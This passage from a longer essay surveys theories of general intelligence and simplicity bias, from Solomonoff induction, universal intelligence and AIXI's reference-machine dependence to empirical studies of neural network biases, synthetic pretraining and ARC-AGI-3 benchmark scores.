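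Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. For any assignment of probabilities to sequences, we can design a code that gives the most likely sequences the shortest descriptions. Someone who expects emeralds to turn blue can then use such a code to call "grue" simple.

The preference for short programs is not arbitrary in one respect. A learner that considers every program must give each one a positive weight, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1 or less. At most 2²⁰ programs, about a million, can have a weight of 2⁻²⁰ or more, so in every language all but a few of the long programs must have very small weights. This does not determine which programs count as short.

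### Length relative to what we already know

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to settle this by asking which programs a learner can obtain. They use the text of *Hamlet* to show that a description can be shorter when we already have more to work with. We could specify the text by writing out the whole play or by providing a compressed file that contains it. With an internet connection, a one-line command that downloads the play is enough, and for someone who knows it by heart, so is the title.

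A learner's *information vantage point* is everything it can already draw on. Mathematically, this is a long string *q* that a program can consult while it runs. For an AI system, *q* might hold its own code, the files on its computer and a copy of the web. *M*^*q*(*x*) is the chance that a computer with access to *q* produces output beginning with *x* when we feed it coin flips. Short programs are the ones that random typing could plausibly produce. Long programs that people have already written don't need to be typed again, because a short command can fetch them from *q*.

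Let *p* be the code of a rival predictor. How much does *p* know about the data that *q* does not already provide? The theorem measures this in bits as

*I*^*q*(*p* : *x*) = log₂ 1/*M*^*q*(*x*) − log₂ 1/*M*^(*p*,*q*)(*x*).

The first term is the loss of the mixture when it can consult only *q*, and the second is its loss when it can consult both *p* and *q*. The difference is the number of bits that the mixture would save on the data *x* if it also had the rival's code. The regret theorem then states that

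loss of *M*^*q* − loss of the rival ≤ *I*^*q*(*p* : *x*) + a constant,

where the constant depends only on the reference machine. The proof takes two steps. A mixture that can consult both *p* and *q* can simply run the rival, so it loses at most a constant more than the rival does. Taking *p* away from it costs *I*^*q*(*p* : *x*) bits, by definition.

The table compares this limit with the older one for three invented rivals. It ignores constants.

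| Rival | Limit from the length of its code | Limit from the new theorem |
|---|---|---|
| A one-gigabyte model that a 500-bit command can download | about 8 billion bits | at most about 500 bits |
| A short program followed by a billion random bits unrelated to the data | about a billion bits | close to zero |
| A program that already contains the next 1,000 coin flips | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits |

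The third rival can beat the mixture by 1,000 bits, but nobody could write it except by extraordinary luck. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can create information about the data that it did not already have. They conclude that no realistic alternative does much better than *M*^*q*.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that *M*^*q* predicts well, as they acknowledge. If every emerald first examined from tomorrow on is blue, *M*^*q* may be badly wrong tomorrow. The theorem would still hold, because a rival that was right would have had information about the change built in. This answers the question of which available method to trust, but not Hume's question of whether the future will resemble the past.

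It also assumes unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their analysis leaves out the trade-off a real learner faces between better predictions and the time needed to compute them. They cite early evidence that neural networks favour simplicity in a similar way, but the theorem applies only to the uncomputable mixture.

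The theorem also leaves some freedom in choosing the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this choice matters little, because a learner with access to a better language can find it in *q*, and because we can choose a machine that keeps the constants small. But the language with the odd one-digit command for ten zeros followed by ones needs a constant only one bit larger. A learner that uses this language satisfies the theorem almost as well as any other, yet after ten zeros it still assigns a 99 per cent probability to the next digit being a 1.

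## Can generality be measured without choosing which environments count?

A predictor that wrongly expects a 1 after ten zeros sees its mistake at the next digit and can recover, but an agent may not be able to recover from a mistake, because its actions affect what happens next. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) nevertheless uses the same preference for short programs to give every possible agent a single score.

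### Weighting environments by simplicity

In their framework, an environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent replies with actions. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent would eventually notice this.

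Legg and Hutter define the *universal intelligence* of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

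The limit on total reward replaces a discount rate, which would make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent would plan only about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a planning horizon, because any horizon would be too short for some task.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" rejects the objection that the no free lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible, because its measure does not weight environments uniformly, and no uniform weighting is possible over infinitely many environments.

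Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the total, while success in a game with a 10-bit program could add almost 0.001. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

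The thesis *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that this weighting overemphasizes the simplest problems and is used in place of a real measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter deliberately chose complexity over difficulty. An environment can be very complex but easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They wanted a score that favours agents that prefer simple hypotheses about their surroundings, even though this preference sometimes leads to failure.

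Nobody can compute the score exactly, because *K* is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that the measure is only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. One way to estimate the score is to generate random programs, treat them as environments and test the agent in each.

### A ranking that depends on the reference machine

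The weights also depend on the language used to measure program length. Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons. An environment called Same rewards it whenever it presses the same button as last time, and one called Switch rewards it whenever it changes buttons. The available rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

A "repeater" always presses the same button. A "learner" starts by changing buttons, and if that earns nothing, it presses the same button from then on. In Same, the learner misses the first reward, which is half the total, and collects the rest.

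| | Repeater | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in Same | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Switch | 0 | 1 |
| Score if Same takes 2 bits and Switch 5 | 0.250 | 0.156 |
| Score if Same takes 5 bits and Switch 2 | 0.031 | 0.266 |

The repeater scores higher than the learner whenever the program for Same is more than one bit shorter than the program for Switch, even though only the learner earns any reward in both environments.

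The full sum includes infinitely many other environments, which could outweigh these two. But Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that we can build a reference machine that weights the scores towards performance in any environment we choose. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if we considered only simple machines.

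Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined how large the effect can be by studying AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI applies the idea of Solomonoff induction to environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under its mixture. It has the highest possible universal intelligence if its mixture and the score use the same reference machine.

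The main construction starts with any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as doing nothing, and defines a strict environment based on it. This environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives no more reward.

Suppose AIXI's new mixture gives the strict environment a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.005. While AIXI does nothing, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. AIXI remains about 99 per cent confident that any action would end all its rewards. Acting therefore has an expected value below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it would earn the full reward in the ordinary mixture. AIXI will do nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.01.

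Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the scores:

- For any given reference machine, some versions of AIXI that use another machine score almost as low as any agent can.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores close to 0 while the best agents score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

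### Why acting is harder than predicting

Changing the mixture would do little harm to a predictor. Since the ordinary mixture keeps a weight of 0.005, the predictor's total loss would rise by at most log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits, however long the sequence. AIXI has no such guarantee.

A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards from its own behaviour, but it may never learn what a button does if it never presses it.

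The other reason is that a mistake can be irreversible. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the one it presses first determines whether it gets full reward forever or no reward forever. The agent must choose before it has any experience to guide it, and it can't undo the choice later. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that always presses the same button first scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

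AIXI can even fail at a prediction task if it treats the task as a series of actions. Leike and Hutter consider a policy that gets only every third binary digit right. If AIXI's mixture gives enough weight to environments where any departure from this policy ends all rewards, AIXI will follow the policy and do worse than random guessing. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the possible loss of later rewards doesn't affect its choices, and it predicts well.

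Comparing policies without weighting environments doesn't help. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is. If a rival policy would act differently at some point, there is an environment that gives full reward from then on for the original policy's action and none for the rival's. Belot could show that some predictors are strictly better than others because he ignored early mistakes, but here an early mistake can determine all later rewards.

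More exploration reduces the dependence on the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on every reference machine. However, "best possible" means the best from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent can meet the standard by entering a trap where every action earns almost no reward. An agent must also try actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

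We might instead exclude strange reference machines, for example by requiring that a short program can translate between each machine and an ordinary one. The machine that makes AIXI do nothing could pass this test, since "do nothing" has a short description and emulating the ordinary machine on it takes only about seven extra bits. We would also have to choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Every optimality result they review for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the choice of reference machine.

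### Stating the distribution

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one of a family of measures that add up an agent's rewards across environments, using any non-negative weights. We can therefore also approach generality by stating the weights openly, without claiming that they are universal.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power, memory and time. A system must then satisfy nine conditions, which cover breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer from earlier tasks, the ability to combine skills, robustness, autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and obedience to constraints.

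A system has breadth, for example, if it reaches a threshold score on all but a small share δ of tasks drawn from the distribution. If the threshold is 70 out of 100 and δ is 5 per cent, the system must score 70 or more on at least 95 per cent of tasks.

Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Majumdar proves this by putting all the weight on either a task the system does well or one it does badly. We learn little about intelligence from this, because almost any property defined by an average depends on what we average over. In the proof, Majumdar also doesn't check conditions such as transfer, which a good score on one task cannot establish.

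The second theorem concerns small shifts in the task distribution. Suppose a system passes every task in the family except folding a fitted sheet, which rarely comes up. If we change the distribution so that 6 per cent of tasks involve folding one, the system fails more than 5 per cent of the time and no longer has breadth.

The proof requires a shift larger than δ, although Majumdar describes the result as fragility under "arbitrarily small" shifts. Moving at most 1 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others can raise the failure rate by at most one percentage point. A system that fails 0.1 per cent of tasks would then fail at most 1.1 per cent, well within the limit of 5 per cent. Arbitrarily small shifts can remove breadth only from a system already exactly at the limit.

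His theorem on robustness has a similar problem. It states that a system fails the robustness condition if some permitted change to the tasks noticeably lowers its performance on any nonzero share of them. But the condition allows a certain share of failures. If it allows 5 per cent and the change harms performance on 1 per cent of the tasks, the system still meets the condition.

Graded measures avoid much of the fragility. Majumdar also defines a system's average performance under the distribution. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1 per cent of the probability changes this average by at most 0.01, so a system with an average of 0.80 stays between 0.79 and 0.81. The gap between two systems changes by at most 0.02, so the same shift cannot reverse a lead larger than that.

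Majumdar's other graded measure is less stable. It takes the highest score that a system reaches on at least a given share of tasks. If a system scores 0.9 on exactly 95 per cent of tasks and 0 on the rest, its score at the 95 per cent level is 0.9, but that score falls to 0 if the system fails even slightly more often.

Average scores still depend on the distribution of tasks, since a large shift can change them as much as we like. Majumdar proves that, for a finite family of tasks, a system's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. He takes this to rule out any distribution-independent standard based on a fixed average score. But a pocket calculator that correctly adds every pair of one-digit numbers has a perfect average under every distribution over those hundred sums. So a system can score well under every distribution if the family of tasks is narrow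 enough. To do so for a broad family, it would need to have no serious weakness on any task.

Once we have stated a distribution, we can test a system on a sample of tasks from it. If the system has also learned from those tasks, its average score on them may differ from its average over the whole distribution. Majumdar cites a limit on the expected gap. For scores from 0 to 1, it is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *I* measures how much information the system has absorbed from them. With 10,000 tasks and an *I* of 50, the limit is 0.1. The limit holds only if the tasks are drawn independently from the stated distribution.

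### Using human tasks as the scope

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts only tasks within the range of human experience, and defines generality as the ability to handle entirely new ones. He acknowledges that this is general "in a limited sense". A wider ability, which he calls universality, would cover any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe, but he does not consider it a reasonable goal for AI.

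Even universality is much narrower than generality over every logically possible task. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Chollet as saying that the tasks relevant to our universe do not follow the uniform distribution assumed by the no free lunch theorem, because the universe's physical laws make it a specialised environment. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out generality in Chollet's sense, although he had earlier cited it against general intelligence.

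Chollet also wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not just which skills it already has. A test should therefore use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Otherwise, the developers can solve the tasks themselves and build in the answers. His example is OpenAI Five, a system that could play the video game Dota 2 with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. After training on 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players, but within days of its public release, less skilled players found strategies that reliably beat it.

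The weak point of this approach is its use of humans as the standard. Majumdar objects that people differ in their abilities, education, culture and access to tools, so "human-level" doesn't specify a set of tasks or a budget. The range of human tasks also changes over time. For example, nobody wrote software two centuries ago.

Yampolskiy objects that a human scope leaves out abilities that people lack, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or predicting someone's age from an image of their retina. A strictly human scope would give a system no credit for being able to learn thousands of such skills. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Putnam's argument implies that no program could meet this standard taken literally. Chollet's standard is more achievable, but someone has to decide which human tasks to include.

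### Success at each level of difficulty

A specialist and a generalist can have the same average score. Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, each with 50 arithmetic tasks and 50 language tasks. The generalist solves every task at the five easiest levels and none at the harder ones. The specialist solves every arithmetic task and no language tasks. Both solve 500 of the 1,000 tasks.

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure an agent's *generality* separately from its *capability*. They plot the agent's success rate against difficulty. Capability is the total area under the curve, while generality depends on how the successes are distributed. An agent is most general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails at everything beyond it. Such an agent is more general than one with equal capability that succeeds half the time at every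 level.

A weak agent can therefore be very general. An agent that solves every level-one task and nothing else has a sharper cut-off than the arithmetic specialist, although it solves only 100 tasks. Generality in this sense is useful only alongside capability.

The measure also depends on which tasks appear at each level. If we removed the language tasks, the arithmetic specialist would succeed at every remaining task, and the results would not show its narrowness.

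Someone also has to define difficulty. Judging it by how often people fail makes humans the standard again, while the length of the simplest good solution depends on a reference machine.

Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, reduces this second problem for sequence puzzles. It includes only puzzles whose best explanation is much simpler than any alternative, so a modest change of reference machine is less likely to change the answer. One puzzle asks for the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because one series runs a, c, e, g and the other runs a, z, y, x. The test gives this puzzle a complexity of 12, compared with 9 for a, d, g, j. The complexity measure takes running time into account, which makes it computable. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the test for covering only passive prediction, which doesn't require the agent to act.

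### Does relative mean arbitrary?

All of these methods require choosing which environments count, but this doesn't make their results arbitrary. Once we have fixed the tasks, their weights and the scoring rule, an agent's score is a matter of fact that anyone can check by repeating the test.

We can also find out how much a conclusion depends on the choice. In the two-button example, the learner beats the repeater unless Same has more than twice the weight of Switch. People who disagree about the weights may therefore still agree on the ranking. If one agent does better than another on every task in a family, it ranks higher under every distribution over that family.

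Evidence can help us choose the weights if we know what the measure is for. A hospital that wants an assistant for its doctors can look at the questions its doctors have asked and estimate how often each kind comes up. A test of only chess problems would be a bad choice for that purpose, even though it also has a well-defined distribution. The hospital still has to assume that future questions will resemble past ones, as it does whenever it relies on past experience.

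The choice of environments is much harder to defend if the aim is to rank all possible agents for no particular purpose, because there are no records to consult. Leike and Hutter showed that some permissible reference machines put an agent that does nothing near the top of the ranking, and others put AIXI near the bottom.

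## Do today's AI systems carry one bias that works across unrelated tasks?

A ranking of every possible agent depends on which environments we count, but we can still test whether real learners do well on seemingly unrelated tasks. Goldblum and colleagues began with convolutional networks, which engineers designed to recognise images. The structure of these networks builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers instead gave the networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and online clicks. They turned each row into an image by assigning each column to a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation. The networks still predicted the labels well.

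Their explanation uses a standard bound. Suppose a trained classifier has a description of *K* bits in a language chosen beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new cases exceeds its error on *n* independent training examples by at most

√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

For a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and has 50,000 training examples, this gap is at most about 8 percentage points with 99 per cent probability. At 10,000 bits, the limit is about 26 points. The image networks compressed so well that the bound nearly matched their measured error on the tables. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions accounts for almost all of the networks' success.

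The bound applies to any classifier that fits its data and has a short description. It doesn't explain why training finds such a classifier when a large network could represent many others that fit equally well. It also doesn't show that an image network is the best choice for tabular data, since a method designed for tables may have a lower error.

Cross-validation's guarantee stays useful even for a very large pool of specialists. Picking one of 100 million models takes only 27 bits, so with 20,000 validation examples the same formula gives a gap of at most 2.4 points with 99 per cent probability. (The paper gives a looser figure of 3.4.) Together, the pool and the selection procedure form a single learner that can handle all the specialists' tasks. The guarantee weakens as the pool grows. A near state-of-the-art vision network fits into 280 characters of code, but for a pool of every program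 of that length, at eight bits per character, the formula would allow a gap of about 20 points.

Specialised models can also be combined. GoogLeNet, a small vision network, does well on small image collections but poorly on the much larger ImageNet, and a large transformer called ViT-B/16 does the reverse. Goldblum and colleagues added the two networks' outputs together and penalised reliance on the transformer. The combined model used the transformer where the data justified it, and did well on both the small collections and ImageNet.

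### Simple sequences

To see whether language models favour simple patterns, the same researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions. An expression could contain the number 2, the position *i*, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it.

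GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave sequences probabilities that fell exponentially as their complexity rose, much as Solomonoff induction does. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the smallest did. But GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the web, where simple sequences are common, so it might have learned the preference there.

Because an untrained network has not learned from any text, the researchers gave GPT-2, an earlier model, random weights and had it generate binary sequences of ten symbols, with new weights for each sequence. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Only 10 of the 1,024 possible sequences have a block of three symbols or fewer, but the untrained networks produced low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than high-complexity ones.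 They could also predict the next symbol in simple sequences. Wolpert's theorem requires their accuracy to average exactly one half over all 1,024 sequences, so lower accuracy on irregular sequences offsets their success on simple ones.

Repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity, though. A network that tends to repeat itself has no head start on 0, 3, 8, 15.

### Turning the preference down

A network's preference for simple functions might not be the reason it predicts well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the preference while keeping the network's design and training data the same. They changed the spread of the network's random initial weights. With the activation function they used, a wider spread weakens the preference.

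The main task was to learn a function with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network trained on the answers for 64 combinations and predicted the answers for the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any given set of 64 training answers.

To measure the preference for simple functions before training, Mingard and colleagues filled the network with random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity with a measure based on file compression. Then they trained networks whose starting weights had either a narrow or a wide spread until each network got all 64 known answers right. On simple target functions, the networks with the wide spread made many more mistakes on unseen inputs than those with the narrow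 spread. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the known answers did no better than chance. On very complex targets, both kinds of network and the random learner did badly.

The wide-spread network was still strongly biased toward simple functions, and was about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. This bias was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^*K* functions with a complexity of *K* bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), the number of functions and the probability of each cancel, so all levels of complexity are equally likely. If each instead has a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*/2), any one 20-bit function is about a trillion times as likely as any one 100-bit function, but the 100-bit functions together are about a trillion times as likely as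 the 20-bit functions together. In the narrow-spread network, the two factors nearly cancelled.

The pattern also appeared with photographs and handwritten digits, where a wider spread of weights led to more errors. The simpler network's advantage shrank when the experimenters corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels. The differences in errors are good evidence that the preference itself matters, since the networks learned from the same examples and fitted them perfectly.

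But these were small networks, and Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity. They also couldn't make the preference for simple functions much stronger than usual. Too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to learn.

It is less clear why networks have this preference. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs. A related result by Arthur Jacot connects a measure of weight size to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the network's function. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that practical training methods may not minimise that measure.

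### Training on random computation

If text, images and sound share some computable patterns, a network might learn those patterns before training on any text, images or sound. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs run under a time limit. The networks learned to approximate Solomonoff induction, and this learning transferred to other algorithmic sequences.

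*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) extended the idea to real data, using random neural networks in place of random programs. A string of random characters contains nothing to learn, but passing it through a recurrent network with random weights gives it some regularity, and further random networks can add more. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million such sequences, then tested them without further training on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript and the Linux source code.

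Guessing evenly among 256 symbols takes 8 bits per character. The models used far fewer bits on all of the real data. They also did better than a Markov model, which predicts each character from at most the five before it, using frequencies in the same passage. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

But on most of Bloem's artificial tests, the models did no better than the Markov model. In one test, each block is six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. The first half of each block determines the second, so a perfect predictor would average a loss of only half a bit per character. The trained model could not achieve this, though a short program could. Bloem admits that "universal" slightly overstates what his method achieves.

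Bloem also found that training on random recurrent networks worked better than training on the random programs Grau-Moya's team used, even when both sources took about the same time to run. He suggests that recurrent networks may make better use of modern chips, or may produce patterns more like those of language. The second possibility is a practical version of the reference machine problem, since both sources are meant to cover computable patterns in general.

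### Searching for useful programs

Most random programs print nothing worth learning, so Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained a network to find better ones. This "generator" writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and another network, the "learner", predicts the bytes those programs print. Both networks start with random weights.

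The generator gets a higher reward when a program's output would change the learner's weights in the direction they have already been moving. Output that the learner has mastered would barely change the weights, and random output would tend to push them in unrelated directions, so the reward favours patterns that the learner is in the middle of learning. Rewarding the generator for difficulty would not work, because a program can make its output hard to predict by adding random bytes.

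Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found no program for any of these sequences among 164 million drawn at random.

They tested the learner on natural data without training it on any. To describe how its loss *L* fell as computing power *C* increased, they fitted the curve

*L* = *E* + *A* *C*^(−*b*),

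where *E* is a floor that more computing does not lower. The table compares the exponent *b* with published values for models trained directly on each kind of data.

| Test data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

With an exponent of 0.123, ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Similar exponents therefore imply similar rates of improvement, but not equally good predictions. A model trained without any text cannot identify the author of *Hamlet*, however much self-play it does.

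The exponents are also imprecise. For images from one collection, the fitted exponent was 0.145 with the bytes in one order and 0.066 with them in another. Natural data also had a small influence, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA. All of their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3.

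The comparisons with other training data are more informative than the exponents. A learner trained on programs drawn at random from the same language improved much more slowly than one trained by self-play. A third learner, trained on sentences from artificial grammars with the nested structure of human language, beat self-play on text and code but did far worse on images, music and speech.

Self-play also helped the learner pick up new tasks from worked examples in its input, without any change to its weights. After enough examples, it could reverse a string or look up a stored item almost perfectly. When adding numbers, it got the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight. The grammar-trained learner did well only at looking up items, and the one trained on random programs showed little sign of learning any of the six tasks.

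This early training also reduces the amount of natural data needed later. In further training on sound recordings, a network that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, and on images it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. By the end, most of its lead in accuracy had gone. Bloem found the same pattern on Wikipedia and Linux code, where his pre-trained model reached a similar final result about a million examples sooner. Neither comparison counts the synthetic training itself, which makes sense only if many later tasks share it.

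### What synthetic data cannot explain

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the training data alone cannot explain these results, because a learner can fit any set of training inputs, even one drawn from Solomonoff's own mixture, and still do anything on inputs it has not seen. A learner that stores every synthetic sequence and guesses at random on everything else would fit its training data perfectly but predict Wikipedia no better than chance. A network that does better must already have tended to extend patterns in one way rather than another.

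The objection is correct, but the data still matter. Cowsik and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three kinds of synthetic data and got three different profiles of ability. The network's initial bias affects what it learns from training, and training then gives it a more specific bias for the next task.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the evidence that real data and neural networks share a preference for low complexity, but their objections about the choice of language and about judging future tasks by past ones apply here too. The experiments can therefore show that one bias has suited many tasks in our world, but not why the world is like that.

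### Where the abilities stop

A bias that works across many tasks can still fail on some. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer spends a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many simple algorithms. They cite studies in which transformers failed at simple problems with recursive structure, or learned shortcuts that worked only on familiar cases. Transformers therefore do not favour all short programs, because some take more steps to run than a transformer can perform.

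Tasks can also compete for a network's limited capacity. *Negative transfer* occurs when training on one task makes a learner worse at another. In a 2020 paper, Alexis Conneau and colleagues reported an example in language models trained on up to 100 languages. Adding languages at first improved performance on those with little text, because the models could use what they had learned from related languages. Beyond a certain number of languages, overall performance fell, though making the model larger reduced the problem.

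The no free lunch theorems don't require a model that improves at Swahili to get worse at Urdu, though some people read them as predicting this kind of trade-off. Under a uniform average over tasks, better performance on some tasks does require worse performance on others, but the others can be tasks whose labels look random. The competition between languages came from limited capacity, and more capacity eased it.

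### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark don't usually do badly on others, as we would expect if abilities traded off against each other in practice. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others. A single general factor accounted for much of the variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the scores better than one.

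When test scores share a common factor, we can often use a model's scores on ten tests to make a good guess at its score on an eleventh of the same kind. A common factor is also evidence against a strong trade-off among the tasks tested.

A single factor that explains differences in models' test scores is weak evidence about how the models produce their answers. Suppose three models have memorised the answers to 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the exam questions in every subject. Each model will score the same in law as in chemistry, and one factor will explain all the differences between the models. Yet none of them can answer a question it has not memorised, and nothing it knows about law helps it with chemistry. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

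A factor analysis can also miss a bias that every model shares. It uses differences between models, so if all of them had exactly the same preference for simple patterns, or the same weakness, it would not show up. The result also depends on which models and tests we include. A collection of very small and very large models will tend to produce a strong factor, because the large ones are better at nearly everything.

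### The case of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure learning more directly. Its small interactive games come with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

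GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The two results came from different *harnesses*, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The Foundation uses its standard harness for every company's models. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier steps that the model can still consult.

The 37-point difference between harnesses shows that the score depends on both the model and its software. A player that forgets which doors it has tried may fail a game whose rules it could easily have learned, so the standard result may understate what the model can learn. But the higher score can't be fairly compared with the scores of models that ran without similar help. The Foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the comparable figure and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

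Neither score is enough to tell where the ability came from. The Foundation does not publish the games used for these scores, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but its developers could still have trained it on thousands of similar games. The resulting ability would be real, but it would be evidence of wide training rather than of a bias that works on unfamiliar tasks. Chollet made a similar objection to OpenAI Five's success at Dota 2.

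### Useful bias or wide coverage?

A system can succeed on many tasks because it has a bias that suits them all, or because its training covered something close to each of them. We need experiments that change one of these and hold the other fixed to tell which explanation is right.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Training examples and network design | Strength of the simplicity preference | A weaker preference led to more errors on simple targets |
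| Goldblum and colleagues, untrained GPT-2 | No training data | Complexity of the sequence | Networks favoured simple sequences |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Kind of network | Synthetic training data | Self-play transferred more widely, and grammars helped most with text and code |

The first two experiments isolate the bias, because differences in training cannot explain their results. They show that it exists and helps, but only on small problems. The third experiment shows that training can widen or narrow a learner's range even when none of the training data come from the test domains. It also rules out memorised facts as the source of the transfer. The transfer could still come from practice on similar patterns, since a program that copies or counts gives practice in those skills.

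These experiments don't show how much each explanation contributes to the performance of a system like GPT-6 Astra. Its training data include so much human writing that it is hard to find a task that doesn't closely resemble something in them. Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks would be a better test, provided the developers could show that the structure of those tasks was absent from the training data. Wide coverage would be a poor explanation if the system learned many such tasks from few examples, and a widely useful bias would be a poor explanation if it did well only on tasks that resembled its training data.

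## Is human intelligence general or specialised?

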